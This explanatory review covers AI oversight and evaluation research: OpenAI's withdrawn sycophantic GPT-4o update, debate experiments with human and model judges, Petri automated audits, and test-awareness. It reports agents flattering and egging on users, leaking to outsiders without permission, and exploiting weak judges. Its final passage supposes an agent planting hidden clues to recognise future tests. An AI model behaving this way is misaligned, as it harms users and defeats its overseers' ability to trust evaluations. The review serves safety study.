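These results support the premise about human feedback in one respect, because careful people paid to be right still approved of more errors. But the evaluators weren't judging advice about their own lives, and the agent had no information about them, so the study didn't test whether an agent can single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues argue that the study therefore gives a conservative estimate, since an agent that knows something about its users has more ways to influence them. They seem right that such an agent has more opportunity, but users may also notice harms that a paid evaluator would not, such as a kettle that never arrives.

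### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believed that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

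The case is good evidence that feedback from real users can contribute to harmful sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it did not report evidence that the model had learned to target a vulnerable group.

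Before the release, automated test results generally looked good, and real users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Replacing simulated users with real ones therefore doesn't make a test safe if the test still measures the short-term approval that the agent has learned to win.

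### When a weaker model plays the human judge

The failures described so far arise because people can't always recognise a bad answer. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the answer that seems right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is correct only half the time. A weaker model can play the judge, on the assumption that the gap between it and the debaters resembles the gap between a person and a much more capable AI.

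*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used both people and weaker models as judges. The debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped both kinds of judge. In the consultancy experiments, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises them, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved.

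Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used models for every role and included tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. A reader who took the model judges as substitutes for people might conclude that debate helps only when the judge lacks information the debaters have.

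A direct comparison of people and models gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate debates on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. They had people and several other models choose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The experiments involved 507 people.

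| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People's scores rose by 16 points after a debate, while the fall after consultancy was too small to distinguish from chance. Results for models varied, with no comparable gain in most tests. One possible reason is that the two models in the table already knew most of the answers, judging by their scores before the debate, so they were poor stand-ins for someone who had never heard of the topic. Carro and colleagues also used several techniques to give the model judges mistaken beliefs, but a model told to hold a belief may not give it up for the same reasons as a person who really holds it.

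The improvement among people has a p-value of 0.028, which is moderate evidence for an effect of uncertain size. The evidence is much weaker for Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They base it on a rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4% when they asked people about something the debate hadn't covered, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so chance could easily explain it.

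An earlier human study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had the same result on the main comparison. Among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, debate raised accuracy in judging factual claims about it from 64.2% to 71.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The effect was less pronounced among people with sceptical views, so human judges can't be treated as a uniform group. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the decisions of 369 people who had read a debate about who had committed a crime. It asked about bias only after they had chosen a side, so that the questions wouldn't put them on their guard. Model judges have biases too, but researchers can't assume that these match people's biases.

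Experiments with model judges can show that an oversight method can fail, but they may rank methods differently from experiments with people. The results apply more directly if developers plan to use a weaker model as the supervisor, because the judge is then no longer a substitute for a person. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 project that gives reason for caution about that plan. Debaters trained against a weaker model judge became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

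### Audits in which a model plays the user

Researchers can also search an existing agent for misbehaviour instead of training one to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates this search. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to play a patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning them. A model called the auditor then writes the user's messages and invents the agent's tools and their outputs. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 measures, including deception and encouragement of delusions.

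An auditor that can retry until something goes wrong is useful for finding possible failures but not for estimating how common they are. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which instructions the researcher chose.

The tool can also test what causes a behaviour. In one set of experiments, agents working inside a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing, and some reported it to outsiders without permission. They did so less often when senior managers weren't involved or when they were expected to report to a human user. Agents sometimes reported companies for harmless acts too, such as pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the agents were partly acting out a story. If so, the behaviour found in the audit was real but might not appear outside fiction.

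### Agents that notice the conversation is artificial

The auditor gives an agent many clues that it is in a test. In some early Petri transcripts, messages carried dates from before the end of the agent's training data. Anthropic also found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real chatbot users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message, although it was instructed to write in lower case with imperfect grammar.

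The effect on a test result can be written as

observed rate = (1 − s) · m + s · t

where s is the share of tests that the agent recognises, m is how often it misbehaves when it takes the conversation for real, and t is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test. Suppose s is 80% and m is 5%. If the agent always behaves well in tests it recognises, the observed rate is 1%, a fifth of the real one. If it treats them as fiction and misbehaves in 20% of them, the observed rate is 17%.

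Awareness of being tested seems to improve some models' behaviour and worsen that of others. According to Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which report the company's safety tests, Claude models misbehaved more when researchers made them less aware of being tested. Other researchers have found some models whose behaviour is less concerning when they are less aware. A developer therefore can't adjust a test score for this awareness without knowing how it affects the particular agent being tested.

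Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together these reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47%. The estimate counts only cases in which the agent mentioned its suspicion, so it may miss agents that noticed and wrote nothing. The changes also led several agents to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the planted opportunity was less obvious and they overlooked it. A lower score in a more realistic test may therefore mean that the agent didn't notice the opportunity.

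Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent non-profit was taking over the tool's development. Anthropic describes a new add-on, Dish, that runs the agent with its real instructions and inside its usual software, so the auditor has less to invent.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested Dish alongside critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message and a copy of the agent under test criticises them and picks the most realistic. To measure realism, the researchers showed the agent an audit and a real conversation side by side and asked which was real. With critique refinement, all four models tested chose the audit more often, but the rate stayed below the 50% that would mean the two were indistinguishable.

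The same experiments show why the choice of method should depend on the claim an audit is meant to support. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor explore more branches of each conversation, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour, but the audits were less realistic. Exploring branches is therefore better for finding out what an agent can do wrong, while realism matters more if a developer wants to treat a clean result as reassurance.

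### When agent, user and judge share a blind spot

An automated audit may use models from one company, or even a single model, as the agent, the user and the judge. In the Williams experiment, one Llama model played both agent and user in most settings. Similar models may have learned similar mistakes, so the simulated user may not object to the agent's error and the judge may not penalize it.

Adding judges helps only if they miss different things. If two judges each overlook a fraction p of failures, and their oversights have a correlation of ρ, the share that both overlook is

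p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two judges each miss 20% of failures and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%, and if the correlation is 1, the second judge catches no failures that the first misses.

Petri's developers looked for such similarity by having five models serve as both auditor and judge in every combination. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but was closer to those judges when rating other companies' models. Anthropic calls the evidence of favouritism slight, and the comparison can't detect an error that all five judges share. Such an error could be revealed only by people or by a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a program that compares the agent's claim with the booking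 record in booking-assistance.

In critique refinement, the agent under test helps make the test realistic by criticising its messages, which works as long as the criticism is honest. An agent that wanted to recognise future tests could approve messages containing a clue that only its copies would notice. Realism ratings would not reveal this if the same agent supplied them.
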